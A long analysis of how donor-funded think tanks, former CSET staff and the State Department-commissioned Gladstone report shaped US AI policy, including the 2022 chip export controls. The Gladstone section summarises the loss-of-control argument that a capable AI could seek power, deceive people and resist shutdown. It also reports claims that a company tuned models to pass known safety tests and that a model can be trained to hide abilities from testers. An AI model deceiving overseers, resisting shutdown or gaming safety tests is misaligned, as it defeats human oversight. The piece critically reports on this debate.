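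CSET also published on how AI systems cause harm and on biological threats, though Murdick had been less alarmed than RAND's Jeff Alstott when they testified together. Its 2025 workshop on AI systems that automate AI research dealt more directly with the fears behind AI 2027. Toner wrote that AI insiders talked about the subject constantly and policymakers hardly at all. CSET held the workshop in private, then published where the experts agreed and disagreed, which gave officials more than one side's forecast.

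CSET did not list Open Philanthropy among its donors for 2025, but it may still have been spending Open Philanthropy's money, because it had expected the 2021 grant to last through that year. The largest donors it listed were Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. In 2025 three CSET researchers argued in The Hill that a congressional moratorium on state AI laws would stifle innovation and endanger national security. The article probably did not please CSET's corporate donors, since technology companies have lobbied for federal law to override state rules.

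### CNAS's grants and Paul Scharre

CNAS works on defense and foreign policy generally, and AI is only part of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* and Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* list two grants to CNAS, and related pages list three others.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Danzig's outreach to officials on technological risks |
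| October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| September 2021 | $101,187 | Working group on the risks of military AI |
| July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years |
| After July 2022 | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance, over three years |

These five grants come to about $14 million, nearly all of it for the two large programs on AI governance. The 2021 working group brought together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for ways to keep military AI from causing a war by miscalculation. Like Danzig's work, it fit Open Philanthropy's concern about arms races better than a policy of beating China would.

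In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico singled out the $117,000 grant for Scharre, a CNAS researcher, because he had "since advocated" licensing advanced AI. The article did not report his arguments. The grant is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy bought his support for licensing, because it was small and came two years before ChatGPT appeared. The $5.1 million that CNAS received in July 2022 for work on AI governance would have been stronger evidence, since it was much larger and closer to the licensing debate. CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money only for purposes in keeping with its mission.

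Other critics focused on different donors. Responsible Statecraft (2021) published a report accusing CNAS of advancing its donors' interests in the name of national security, and pointed to contributions from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The donor list CNAS published for the year from October 2022 could support concerns about several donors. Open Philanthropy, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and an Air Force office each gave $500,000 or more. CSET gave at least $250,000, some of which probably came from Open Philanthropy. Having many different donors makes it less likely that any one of them controls the research, but the research could still be biased toward views that most of them share, such as the need for a strong military.

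### CNAS's primer on catastrophe

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a guide for national security officials. They thought the public debate was stuck on present harms, such as bias, and human extinction, and that officials were overlooking the dangers in between. They ranked crises by how well governments could cope. Local or regional authorities deal with emergencies and disasters. A catastrophe needs the highest level of national response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential risk would overwhelm every government and end in extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization.

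Their examples of possible catastrophes included AI-assisted biological weapons, a financial meltdown caused by AI trading, and an accidental exchange of fire between countries that rely on AI to command their forces. They also wrote that AI did not yet significantly change the risk of catastrophe in any field, at least in any obvious way. RAND had reached a similar conclusion about chatbots and biological attacks that January.

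Drexel and Withers argued that AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because its government was rushing to develop AI, had a poor record of handling crises and censored news of accidents. This is a reasonable inference from how China is governed, but not one based on a comparison of AI accidents in China and the United States. The argument also suits an audience that already sees China as the main threat. Among other measures, they wanted agencies to study the dangers of using AI in high-risk fields and wanted the government to prepare for disasters that begin abroad.

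Open Philanthropy had more reason to like the primer's subject than its advice. Drexel and Withers told officials not to "over-fixate on worst-case scenarios" at the expense of developing AI, and said that understanding the risks could help the United States "forge ahead with greater confidence." *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a later CNAS report (Egan, Michaels and Withers 2025), has the same idea in its subtitle, *Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership*. It treats safety work as a way to support American leadership, whereas in 2019 Open Philanthropy had worried that officials were too eager for that leadership.

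In July 2024 CNAS held an online panel to discuss the primer with officials and the staff director of a subcommittee, according to CNAS's *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security*. There is no record of what the officials did with its advice.

### Ben Buchanan's appointment

When Matheny moved to the White House in 2021, he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring over Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had been on CSET's founding team. The Washington Examiner's documents show that taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay, so Open Philanthropy could not have pressured him by threatening to stop it.

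At CSET, Buchanan directed the CyberAI project, which CSET says began in January 2020 with money from the Hewlett Foundation. Hewlett's support eventually reached $5 million over five years. Open Philanthropy, the donor that critics suspected, gave far more ($101.9 million), but it was not the only funder of his earlier research.

Even with the reimbursement, the complaint about who gets chosen remains. Open Philanthropy had paid to build a center that made people like Buchanan obvious candidates for government jobs, and the center's first director then hired him. Buchanan was also on leave from his professorship, so he could return to a university whose center still depended on Open Philanthropy. But many academics on loan to the government would be in the same position.

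Buchanan told the Examiner that he had worked throughout his career to ensure "that the United States — not China — leads the world in AI." He also noted that President Trump had used the same act to hire AI experts. His replies leave open whether a wider search would have produced someone with different views, but they make it less likely that he had adopted the donor's priorities, because Open Philanthropy had feared that officials would pursue a goal close to world leadership in AI too single-mindedly.

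The Examiner also suggested that his work served Anthropic, because the company urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the chip export controls he had helped create. That motive is unlikely. CSET was writing about AI chips before Anthropic existed, Matheny had asked Congress for controls on chipmaking equipment in September 2020, and Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the controls. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET scholar who became a White House official, now runs national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. An official's next job can be a better reason for suspicion than his last employer's donors, but nothing suggests that Chhabra was considering a job at Anthropic in 2022.

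### From a chokepoint to the October 2022 rule

The first Trump administration built most of the legal tools that Biden later used. In 2019 it put China's Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but suppliers kept selling to Huawei by arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. The rule allowed it to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei. The administration also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

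Around the same time, CSET scholars including Buchanan, Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote reports calling for the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report in 2021. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China in *Walling Off China* (2025) that "we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain" and that Trump had shown the government had the tools to use it.

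Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who testified alongside Alstott in 2023, called CSET and the commission the two most influential outside bodies on the subject. They overlapped, since Matheny ran CSET and was also a commissioner.

By 2021 Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and McGuire had all joined the Biden administration. They had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. They later extended the plan to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from selling them to China too. Biden approved the plan by early 2022 but urged his staff to keep the controls narrow.

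About six months before the rule came out, Chhabra and Matheny met Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, for breakfast and told him they were planning something big and needed his help, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. Matheny left the administration that June. In August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises, which a former official said made the controls more urgent.

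The Commerce Department issued the rule on October 7, 2022, restricting sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment to make them. Officials would normally refuse a license. At an event held by CNAS (2022) that month, Estevez explained that TSMC could no longer make a restricted chip for the Chinese company that had designed it. The rule could reach that far because every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, as Lawfare pointed out. Allen told The Wire China that the chip limits froze sales to China at roughly the level of early 2020, so they were meant to hold back its future AI rather than cripple it at once.

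Commerce justified the rule with a military scenario in which China would use supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan battles and monitor its citizens. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official then at CSET, said in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* that nothing in the text pointed to a purely economic motive. He saw a change from older controls, which had usually linked a particular item more directly to a particular weapon. Under the new rule, a chip was dangerous because of what China might eventually do with large amounts of computing power. To justify that, officials needed forecasts of AI's military importance, but they did not need to believe that AI might escape human control.

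### Who wrote the rule and who agreed with it

The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously. Several called Chhabra a key architect of the policy who secured the cooperation of four departments and the National Security Council. According to the Examiner, Semafor also called Buchanan a key architect. This is much better evidence of authorship than Politico had for any Horizon fellow.

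| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| CSET scholars proposed controls on chips and equipment, then worked on the policy in the White House | Authorship by former CSET staff |
| The AI commission recommended controls, and its research leader joined the administration | Authorship by a second group |
| Trump's officials restricted Huawei and SMIC in 2019 and 2020 | An origin outside both groups |
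| CNAS published an article backing the rule in November 2022 | Shared belief |
| Anthropic asked Trump to keep the controls in 2025 | Shared belief, more than two years later |
| Estevez joined CSET's advisory board in 2025 | Good relations afterward |

CSET's alumni wrote the restrictions, but that doesn't mean its donor was responsible for them. The new administration wanted controls on chipmaking equipment from the beginning, and many members of Congress in both parties wanted to be tough on Chinese technology. Without CSET, there would probably still have been some new restrictions, perhaps on more individual companies. CSET's alumni may have had more influence on the decision to cover all of China and to include AI chips as well as equipment.

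The policy also went beyond some of the advice behind it. The AI commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. Three weeks before the rule came out, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that a lead of "a couple of generations" was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible." Open Philanthropy, which had warned in 2019 against pursuing superiority, had helped start the careers of officials who wrote the boldest policy for preserving it. Many effective altruists support export controls, so Open Philanthropy may have been content with the result or changed its mind. But its 2019 statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that it set out to buy this policy.

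There is evidence that CNAS agreed with the rule, but not that its staff wrote it. The Wire China does not credit them with it, and CNAS's *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022), which asked Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls, came out seven weeks after Commerce issued the rule.

That article put CNAS partly at odds with some of its donors. Intel, Qualcomm and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, all donated to CNAS in the year that began just before the rule. Applied Materials complained that the American restrictions made it harder to compete with foreign rivals. Endorsing the controls went against the company's interest, but asking Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own equipment makers would have helped it.

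### The controls since 2022

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, quickly designed weaker versions of its products for China, the A800 and H800. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a chip from SMIC that was more advanced than the controls were meant to allow, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The Commerce Department banned the A800 and H800 that October. It had first proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, but three other departments and the White House refused.

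These disputes over performance limits required the kind of technical knowledge that CSET's former staff had brought to the White House. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration went further and introduced worldwide controls on AI chips and the weights of closed AI models, which developers keep private, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia called the rules a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret."

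Trump's administration rescinded that worldwide system in May 2025. The Examiner's statement that it had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports" could suggest that the 2022 controls were abolished too, but Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) makes clear that only the global framework was. In August the administration weakened the controls on China by allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Combs (2025) reported in *'Nvidia has done just fine'* that Buchanan had defended the export policy at a Johns Hopkins University event in April 2025, arguing that America should be "careful where we send" computing power because it had such an advantage in it.

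Buchanan was by then making the case from outside government, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was arguing against it to Trump in person. The administration had also cut the National Security Council so deeply that a former official compared its work on export controls to "trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." Think tanks could still irritate Nvidia. When Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation published a report on chip smuggling to China in March 2025, the company asked him for a meeting within an hour. Nvidia denied there was evidence of smuggling, and Hammond said anyone who believed its account would have to be "totally uninformed."

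In August 2026 CSET researcher Sam Bresnick wrote an article for Barron's about the administration's attempt to promote AI and chip exports while protecting national security. CSET lists it as *How America's Dizzying AI Strategy Plays Into China's Hands*. According to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, the Defense Department, one of CNAS's larger donors, announced that year that it would limit its ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS.

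## The Gladstone report commissioned by the State Department

Agencies can also pay companies to write AI scenarios. In 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company, for $250,000 to assess the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone delivered the report on February 26, 2024, and published it on March 11. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) urged the government to create an agency to license powerful AI models, and its full text raised the idea of making it illegal to train the largest ones. Several news outlets presented the report as a State Department warning, although its first page stated that the views in it were not the department's.

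### How Gladstone won the contract

Gladstone's founders were warning officials about AI well before the State Department commissioned their report. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had run an AI company that went through Y Combinator, the startup program that Sam Altman then led. They told VentureBeat that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, persuaded them that AI would keep improving as companies used more computing power. They left their company and began briefing officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, founded Gladstone with them.

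Officials at the early briefings agreed the risks were serious but said some other team was responsible for them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. In late 2021 the brothers found a receptive office in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with dangers such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed the bureau. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, it asked for bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored, and Gladstone won the contract.

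The company therefore helped create the demand for its own product. Consultants often find work this way, and few firms in 2022 could have claimed to understand both AI and weapons control. But to find out whether AI belonged on its list, the bureau hired people who had spent a year telling officials how dangerous AI could become. The Harrises held that view before the $250,000 contract, so the money did not buy it. The bureau effectively chose its scenario earlier, when it decided to follow up on their briefing.

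The contract comes to about $19,000 a month over the thirteen months that the authors say they worked on the plan, so Gladstone probably needed other income. It ran technical briefings on AI for government employees, and the plan recommended that the government invest heavily in educating officials about AI. Gladstone stood to gain from that advice, though it may well be right.

Open Philanthropy, by contrast, seems to have had no part in the report. *On the Gladstone Report*, a review on the forum LessWrong by a blogger who shares many of Gladstone's fears, states that the company had no funding from or links to effective altruism. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the government needed advice on AI risk that was independent of big technology companies and of "groups with ideological biases." Gladstone was independent of the donors Politico had raised concerns about, but it already had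 firm views on AI when it took the contract.

### More than 200 conversations

Jeremie Harris and his colleagues based the plan on conversations with more than 200 people, including officials from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organizations, security specialists, and "formal and informal contacts" at the companies building the most advanced AI. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Harris said that his team already knew many of the field's main figures. They looked for every important group with an informed opinion, including people skeptical of AI risk, and spoke to executives, policy staff, safety researchers and the engineers who make models more capable. They also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction tried to find faults in their analysis and recommendations.

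This was a sensible way to collect informed opinions, and an outside group without a government contract would have struggled to hold comparable workshops. Gladstone chose the participants rather than sampling at random, and probably drew many of them from its own contacts, so the results are not a survey.

In a companion article, TIME described several of the report's accounts from anonymous employees of AI companies. One person thought their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain an AGI, even though it expected to build one soon. Harris and colleagues wrote that many technical staff privately considered their companies' security too weak to stop a determined, sophisticated thief from stealing a model. One expert accused an unnamed company of adjusting its models to pass safety test questions it knew in advance.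 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's requests for comment.

Jeremie Harris said that people who complained publicly would probably lose their influence inside their companies. That is a good reason to protect their names, and private interviews could reveal worries that public statements would not. But he also called Gladstone a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe. Researchers who were content with their employers had less reason to contact Gladstone, or to say anything worth quoting if interviewed.

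The interviews show that some well-placed people had serious fears, but not how common those fears were. Readers also cannot check the accusation about gamed tests without knowing which company it concerned. The LessWrong reviewer, who already believed the general picture, counted three quoted employees on whether companies could keep control of their systems. Three worried people among 200 would be unremarkable if the other 197 thought things were fine. The reviewer wanted to know what share of the people at each company thought it was unprepared. Gladstone could have reported this without naming anyone if it had asked everybody the same question.

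The probability estimates came from even fewer people. Gladstone asked experts at leading AI companies how likely AI was to cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Gladstone described the estimates as informal and likely to be biased, according to CNN's Matt Egan in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. One of the Harris brothers later wrote on X that they had asked only "5-10" people, according to Krietzberg (2024) in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. He called the 20 percent figure something of an outlier in the same post, but added that people working on the most advanced systems had always given the higher numbers.

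The question was also vague. The LessWrong reviewer pointed out that an election result could have global and irreversible effects. The reviewer thought 4 percent was defensible if the question meant a disaster that killed 1,000 people or did $200 billion of damage, but that the whole range made no sense if it meant human extinction within the year. No such disaster happened in 2024, but this is only weak evidence about who was right, because an event with a 20 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

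### Weaponization and loss of control

Harris and colleagues concentrated on two dangers. The first, weaponization, is the use of AI to do harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, disinformation campaigns or swarms of armed robots. A related Gladstone document describes a hypothetical user who types a one-line command to crash the North American electric grid and gets a response good enough to do it. VentureBeat reported that no AI at the time could fully carry out the attacks Gladstone described, though there were early signs of progress. A month before Gladstone delivered its report, RAND had published its finding that chatbots gave would-be biological attackers no measurable help.

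The argument therefore depended on better models and on who could get hold of them. If companies protected their models badly, a foreign government could steal one. If a company published a model's weights, anyone could download it and cheaply train away its safeguards. Edouard Harris stressed that publication is irreversible, so a model that seemed safe at release could become dangerous later if someone found a new way to adapt it. This part of the argument holds up fairly well because it does not require AI to have goals of its own.

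The second danger is loss of control, in which an AI system becomes so capable that people cannot contain its effects. The argument is that companies do not know how to make sure a system's goals match what people want, and that a highly capable system will look for effective ways to reach whatever goals it has. For most goals, those ways include gaining resources and influence and avoiding being switched off, since a system that is off cannot achieve anything. A capable system with slightly wrong goals might therefore deceive people and resist shutdown even if it does not hate them.

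Harris and colleagues supported their warnings by citing *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2019 mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and others. Gladstone had also developed POWERplay, software for studying power-seeking in AI agents that learn by trial and error, which Edouard Harris announced on LessWrong. The paper's mathematics concerns idealized agents that always choose the best action for their goal. Real AI systems might not behave this way, and the case for a loss of control depends heavily on how closely they come to resemble such agents.

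The report conceded much of this. According to Krietzberg, who read it in full, it said there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. It relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, and acknowledged that this approach had "significant limitations." Jeremie Harris told CNN there was "a growing body of evidence" that AI could become uncontrollable above some level of ability. The two statements are compatible, because nobody can run experiments on a system that does not exist. But as with RAND's newsletter on biological attacks, the statement to a wide audience was more confident than the report.

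The reviewer thought the report had left out another way that people could lose control of AI. Even if engineers kept AI from having the wrong goals, competing companies might choose to hand it more and more decisions because rivals who did so were winning.

Competition was central to Gladstone's reasoning as well. If the first company to build AGI would take most of the profit, every company had a reason to hurry and little immediate reason to pay for safety. Gladstone wrote that all the leading companies expected to reach AGI by the end of the decade. It also acknowledged that the companies might be exaggerating how close they were, and that regulation could do harm if progress was slower than expected.

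Extinction was less prominent in the report than in the press coverage. The full report used the phrase "extinction-level threat to the human species" to describe a worst case. The 13-page executive summary, which a busy official was more likely to read, mentions extinction only in a footnote defining catastrophic risks and in the title of a news article in the bibliography. RAND researchers who later examined whether AI could kill everyone considered it extremely hard to do.

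### A new agency, computing limits and emergency powers

Harris and colleagues proposed five "lines of effort." For the first one to three years, most of the work would fall to the executive branch, which would create an "AI Observatory" to follow the technology, impose temporary safeguards on developers and tighten export controls on AI chips. The government would also train officials, write contingency plans and fund safety research. Later, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and grant licenses. Finally, treaties would extend the system abroad, and an International AI Agency would check that countries complied.

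The Gladstone report said industry self-regulation would not be enough, according to WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*. It also argued against relying on the safety tests that President Biden's order had made a priority. It said that testing can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability but can never prove that it lacks one, and that a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to hide the ability.

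The computing limits attracted most of the criticism. The full report sorted models into tiers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The LessWrong reviewer described the tiers and suggested higher thresholds.

| Tier | Gladstone's example threshold | Consequence | Threshold the reviewer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^23 operations | Developers check whether the model's abilities put it in Tier 3 | 10^24 |
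| 3 | 10^24 operations, or 70 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge | Safety and security requirements, including protection of the model's weights | At least 10^25, more likely 10^26 |
| 4 | 10^25 operations | Too dangerous to develop for now | At least 10^27, more likely 10^28 |

The example threshold for Tier 4 was a tenth of the level at which Biden's order only required companies to report. It might also have covered models already in use. The reviewer cited an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, which would put it in the forbidden tier, but TIME described the example as a limit just above GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the actual figure. If GPT-4 was above the threshold, the rule would have either forced OpenAI to withdraw it or left the company with a product that nobody else could legally match.

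A member of the Gladstone team replied to the review that the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations." They were meant to show how a regulator could calculate thresholds that were consistent with each other, because any fixed figure would soon be out of date. The reviewer accepted this but answered that readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, and that authors should use examples they would choose themselves. That seems right, since a committee aide with a deadline would probably copy the example, as officials may have done with the 10^26 figure in Jeff Alstott's testimony.

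The examples are based on an "AI breakout timeline", which Harris and colleagues defined as the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the best existing one. Their example regime aimed for a timeline of 18 months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and a leading AI chip of the time performed about 10^15 a second, training would take about 665 years on a single chip, or 18 months on fewer than 450 chips running perfectly. Real training wastes some of that capacity, but even 1,000 chips is far fewer than the 350,000 that one commenter on the review attributed to Meta. An 18-month delay would therefore have required tight limits on what quite small companies could do.

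Better algorithms would also weaken any cap on computing power, because developers could get the same abilities from less computing. The report acknowledged this problem and suggested that the new agency consider blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable. Commenters on the review added that a cap would push researchers to work harder on efficiency.

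Gladstone's proposed rules on publishing models were almost as severe. The report said the government should "urgently" consider outlawing the release of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for offenders. It also proposed making developers liable for harm and giving officials emergency powers to deal with fast-moving incidents. According to the reviewer, officials could use those powers to suspend a license, make a company stop particular work or order a general halt. Companies could sue for losses if the order later proved unjustified. The reviewer was uneasy about the word "emergency" but thought the government needed some way to act quickly.

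The report is more modest than the coverage suggests. Its executive summary says that some of its recommendations "may be flawed" and that specialists should vet them. The report also lists the damage that excessive regulation could do to innovation.

### The disclaimer and the headlines

On the first page, Harris and colleagues wrote that they had produced the document "for review by" the State Department, that they were responsible for its contents, and that their views did not reflect those of the department or the government. A State Department official repeated this disclaimer to CNN. The department had commissioned the report as part of its continuing assessment of AI and had not endorsed it.

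An agency does not have to stand behind a report it commissions. The State Department had to receive Gladstone's plan but had no obligation to act on it. It could agree with the diagnosis and reject the remedies, or ignore the document, without explaining its decision publicly. By contrast, officials had to carry out the instructions in Biden's executive order, whoever had drafted them.

News outlets varied in how carefully they distinguished commissioning the report from writing it. TIME's headline accurately called it a "Government-Commissioned Report," and CNN accurately used "State Dept.-commissioned." Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* was also accurate but did not identify who wrote the report. Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024) attributed the report to the government,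 and TweakTown called it "the US State Department report." The headline of *State Dept* (2024), from the Miami radio station WIOD, attributed both the warning of an extinction-level threat and the recommendation for a new federal agency to the department itself. WIOD also wrote that the State Department had compiled the report.

Some of these readers would have learned the truth from the articles, since Hot Air named Gladstone and WIOD mentioned the contract. But many people read only headlines, and a voter or junior aide who saw only WIOD's could reasonably have concluded that American diplomats now expected AI to threaten human survival.

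Gladstone benefited from the association even where outlets described it correctly. An announcement quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* opened by crediting the State Department with commissioning the "first-ever assessment" of its kind. Without the contract, four people with the same opinions would have found it much harder to get an exclusive in TIME and a White House comment to CNN. The LessWrong reviewer, who had read the document closely, still called it "a government report". The reviewer found little in it that an informed reader did not already know, but thought it might help newcomers by giving them social permission to take the danger seriously.

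The State Department's commission gave the scenario some real support as well as the authority of the department's name. Weapons experts from several agencies had argued with the authors in workshops, and a bureau with long experience of dangerous technologies had thought the question worth studying. Those officials did not necessarily agree with the report's conclusions.

### Critics, supporters and the authors' replies

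When CNN asked about the report, White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson called Biden's executive order the most significant action any government had taken on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation, but she did not endorse Gladstone's plan.

Even Gregory Allen, who had asked the Senate six months earlier to license the most advanced models, thought the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs unless an outside shock changed its approach. He sympathized with Gladstone's worry about published weights, but asked whether a ban would simply move open-source developers to Europe.

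David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" but also real threats. He liked the proposal to secure the AI supply chain and thought the five lines of effort were good ways forward. He doubted that AGI was near, or that any government could fully control AI, and he wanted biased algorithms, deepfakes and self-driving cars to get attention too. Someone could evidently reject Gladstone's AGI forecast and still accept many of its remedies, such as protecting models from theft, but a ban on training large models is hard to justify without that forecast.

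Krietzberg also quoted two harsher critics of extinction scenarios. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, had said the year before that there was "no science in X risk," meaning existential risk. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, had told the New Yorker that technology billionaires funded both the people selling AI utopia and those selling AI doom. Venkatasubramanian's objection applies to the loss-of-control argument, which Gladstone admitted lacked direct evidence. Gebru's objection fits this report badly, because taxpayers paid for it.

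Among the report's supporters, the campaign group Control AI found it heartening that senior officials were taking the subject seriously, though the State Department had not said that they were. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the nonprofit Fairly Trained, praised the report's call for the government to act fast.

The Harrises expected opposition from industry and mentioned their own background in it. Jeremie Harris told TIME that they loved the startup motto "move fast and break things," but that it stopped making sense when the possible damage was so great. He warned that a catastrophe could lead governments to shut down all AI research, so the industry had an interest in preventing one. Edouard Harris said he considered open-source models good for the world in general, and that they had spent a long time looking for alternatives to restricting them.

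Jeremie Harris also called the safeguards "common-sense" in his interview with GZERO and said many executives and staff at the leading companies would welcome them. The executive summary calls some of the same measures unprecedented. Executives might have welcomed security standards or government help against spies, but a limit set near the size of GPT-4 would have stopped them from building their next product.

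### After publication

Gladstone planned more briefings, this time to persuade Congress and the executive branch to act on the plan. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT, almost any policymaker would take a researcher's warnings seriously if someone explained them clearly, though few knew what to do. Afterward, he said, the subject became polarized between companies lobbying for light rules and campaigners demanding a complete stop, which made it harder to argue for anything in between. Harris was describing his own difficulty in winning support, but his account fits the timing of the report, which the bureau ordered when few officials had an opinion on AI and received after many had taken sides.

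On the day the report came out, Beall, one of the three people the State Department had paid for the assessment, launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It aimed to raise millions of dollars, make AI safety an issue in the 2024 elections and get legislation through Congress by the end of that year. The group did not tell TIME who had promised it money. Nothing suggests that the State Department's payment went to the super PAC, and Beall had left Gladstone to run the new group. But his immediate move to campaigning for laws on the same subject gave skeptics a reason to see the report as advocacy.

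Congress passed no AI safety law by the super PAC's deadline and has not created the licensing agency. Even if a bill's sponsor had read the report, its influence on the bill would be hard to prove, because others were promoting licensing before Gladstone finished writing. A bill that borrowed one of the report's more unusual ideas, such as breakout timelines or controls on publishing efficiency research, would be better evidence of its influence.

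The State Department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to the risks it monitors, the decision the report was supposed to inform. Its grant notices suggest that the bureau was working on AI anyway. Under *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, the bureau offered $2 million for projects to protect AI research, a goal close to Gladstone's worry about stolen models. Applications were due on May 31, 2024. That autumn, under *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, it offered another $4 million for work on molecular AI models, which could help people design weapons.

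This evidence doesn't show that Gladstone led to either program, since Biden's order had already told many agencies to work on AI and biological risks. In 2026 the State Department offered another $4 million under the second title, with applications due in July, so the work on molecules continued after the administration that commissioned the report had left office. Both programs concern weapons and theft, and neither title mentions an AI system escaping human control.

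## Whether catastrophe scenarios displaced other AI harms

Critics of the fellows, grants and commissioned reports feared that paid advisers would lead Congress to focus on possible AI disasters and neglect people whom AI was already harming. The laws, hearings and lobbying since 2023 provide evidence on whether this happened, though most of it is indirect.

### One chance to legislate

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji argued that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and would lead to "policies that are fundamentally inappropriate." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also argued that it would draw attention away from other harms. He thought Congress could not deal with both because it had very little attention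 to spare for technology and would probably move on after "one shot" at legislation.

The argument also depends on whether the two kinds of danger need different laws. A license for the largest AI models would do nothing for someone unfairly rejected by a small company's hiring software, because the software would probably fall below any licensing threshold. If one law could address both dangers, it would matter much less which one led Congress to pass it.

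RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that "the analytic community can, and should, discuss catastrophic AI risks" while it considers other effects of AI. RAND did both, with one researcher testifying about facial recognition and another about pandemics within a few months. But Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, where a subcommittee with time for one AI bill cannot divide its work the way a large think tank can.

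If the critics were right, hearings and bills on catastrophe should have displaced those on present harms, and any major AI law that passed should have been about catastrophe, whereas Hiday's view was that interest in both could have grown together. Neither side said much about the possibility that Congress would pass almost nothing on either.

### Does reading about extinction make people worry less about bias?

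The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reported three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

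Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how ratings of immediate harms changed among people who had read about existential risk, compared with the control group.

| Study | Participants | Capability (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the U.S. | +0.18 | Not measured | Not measured |
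| May 2024 | 1,500 in the U.S., 1,500 in the UK | Not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
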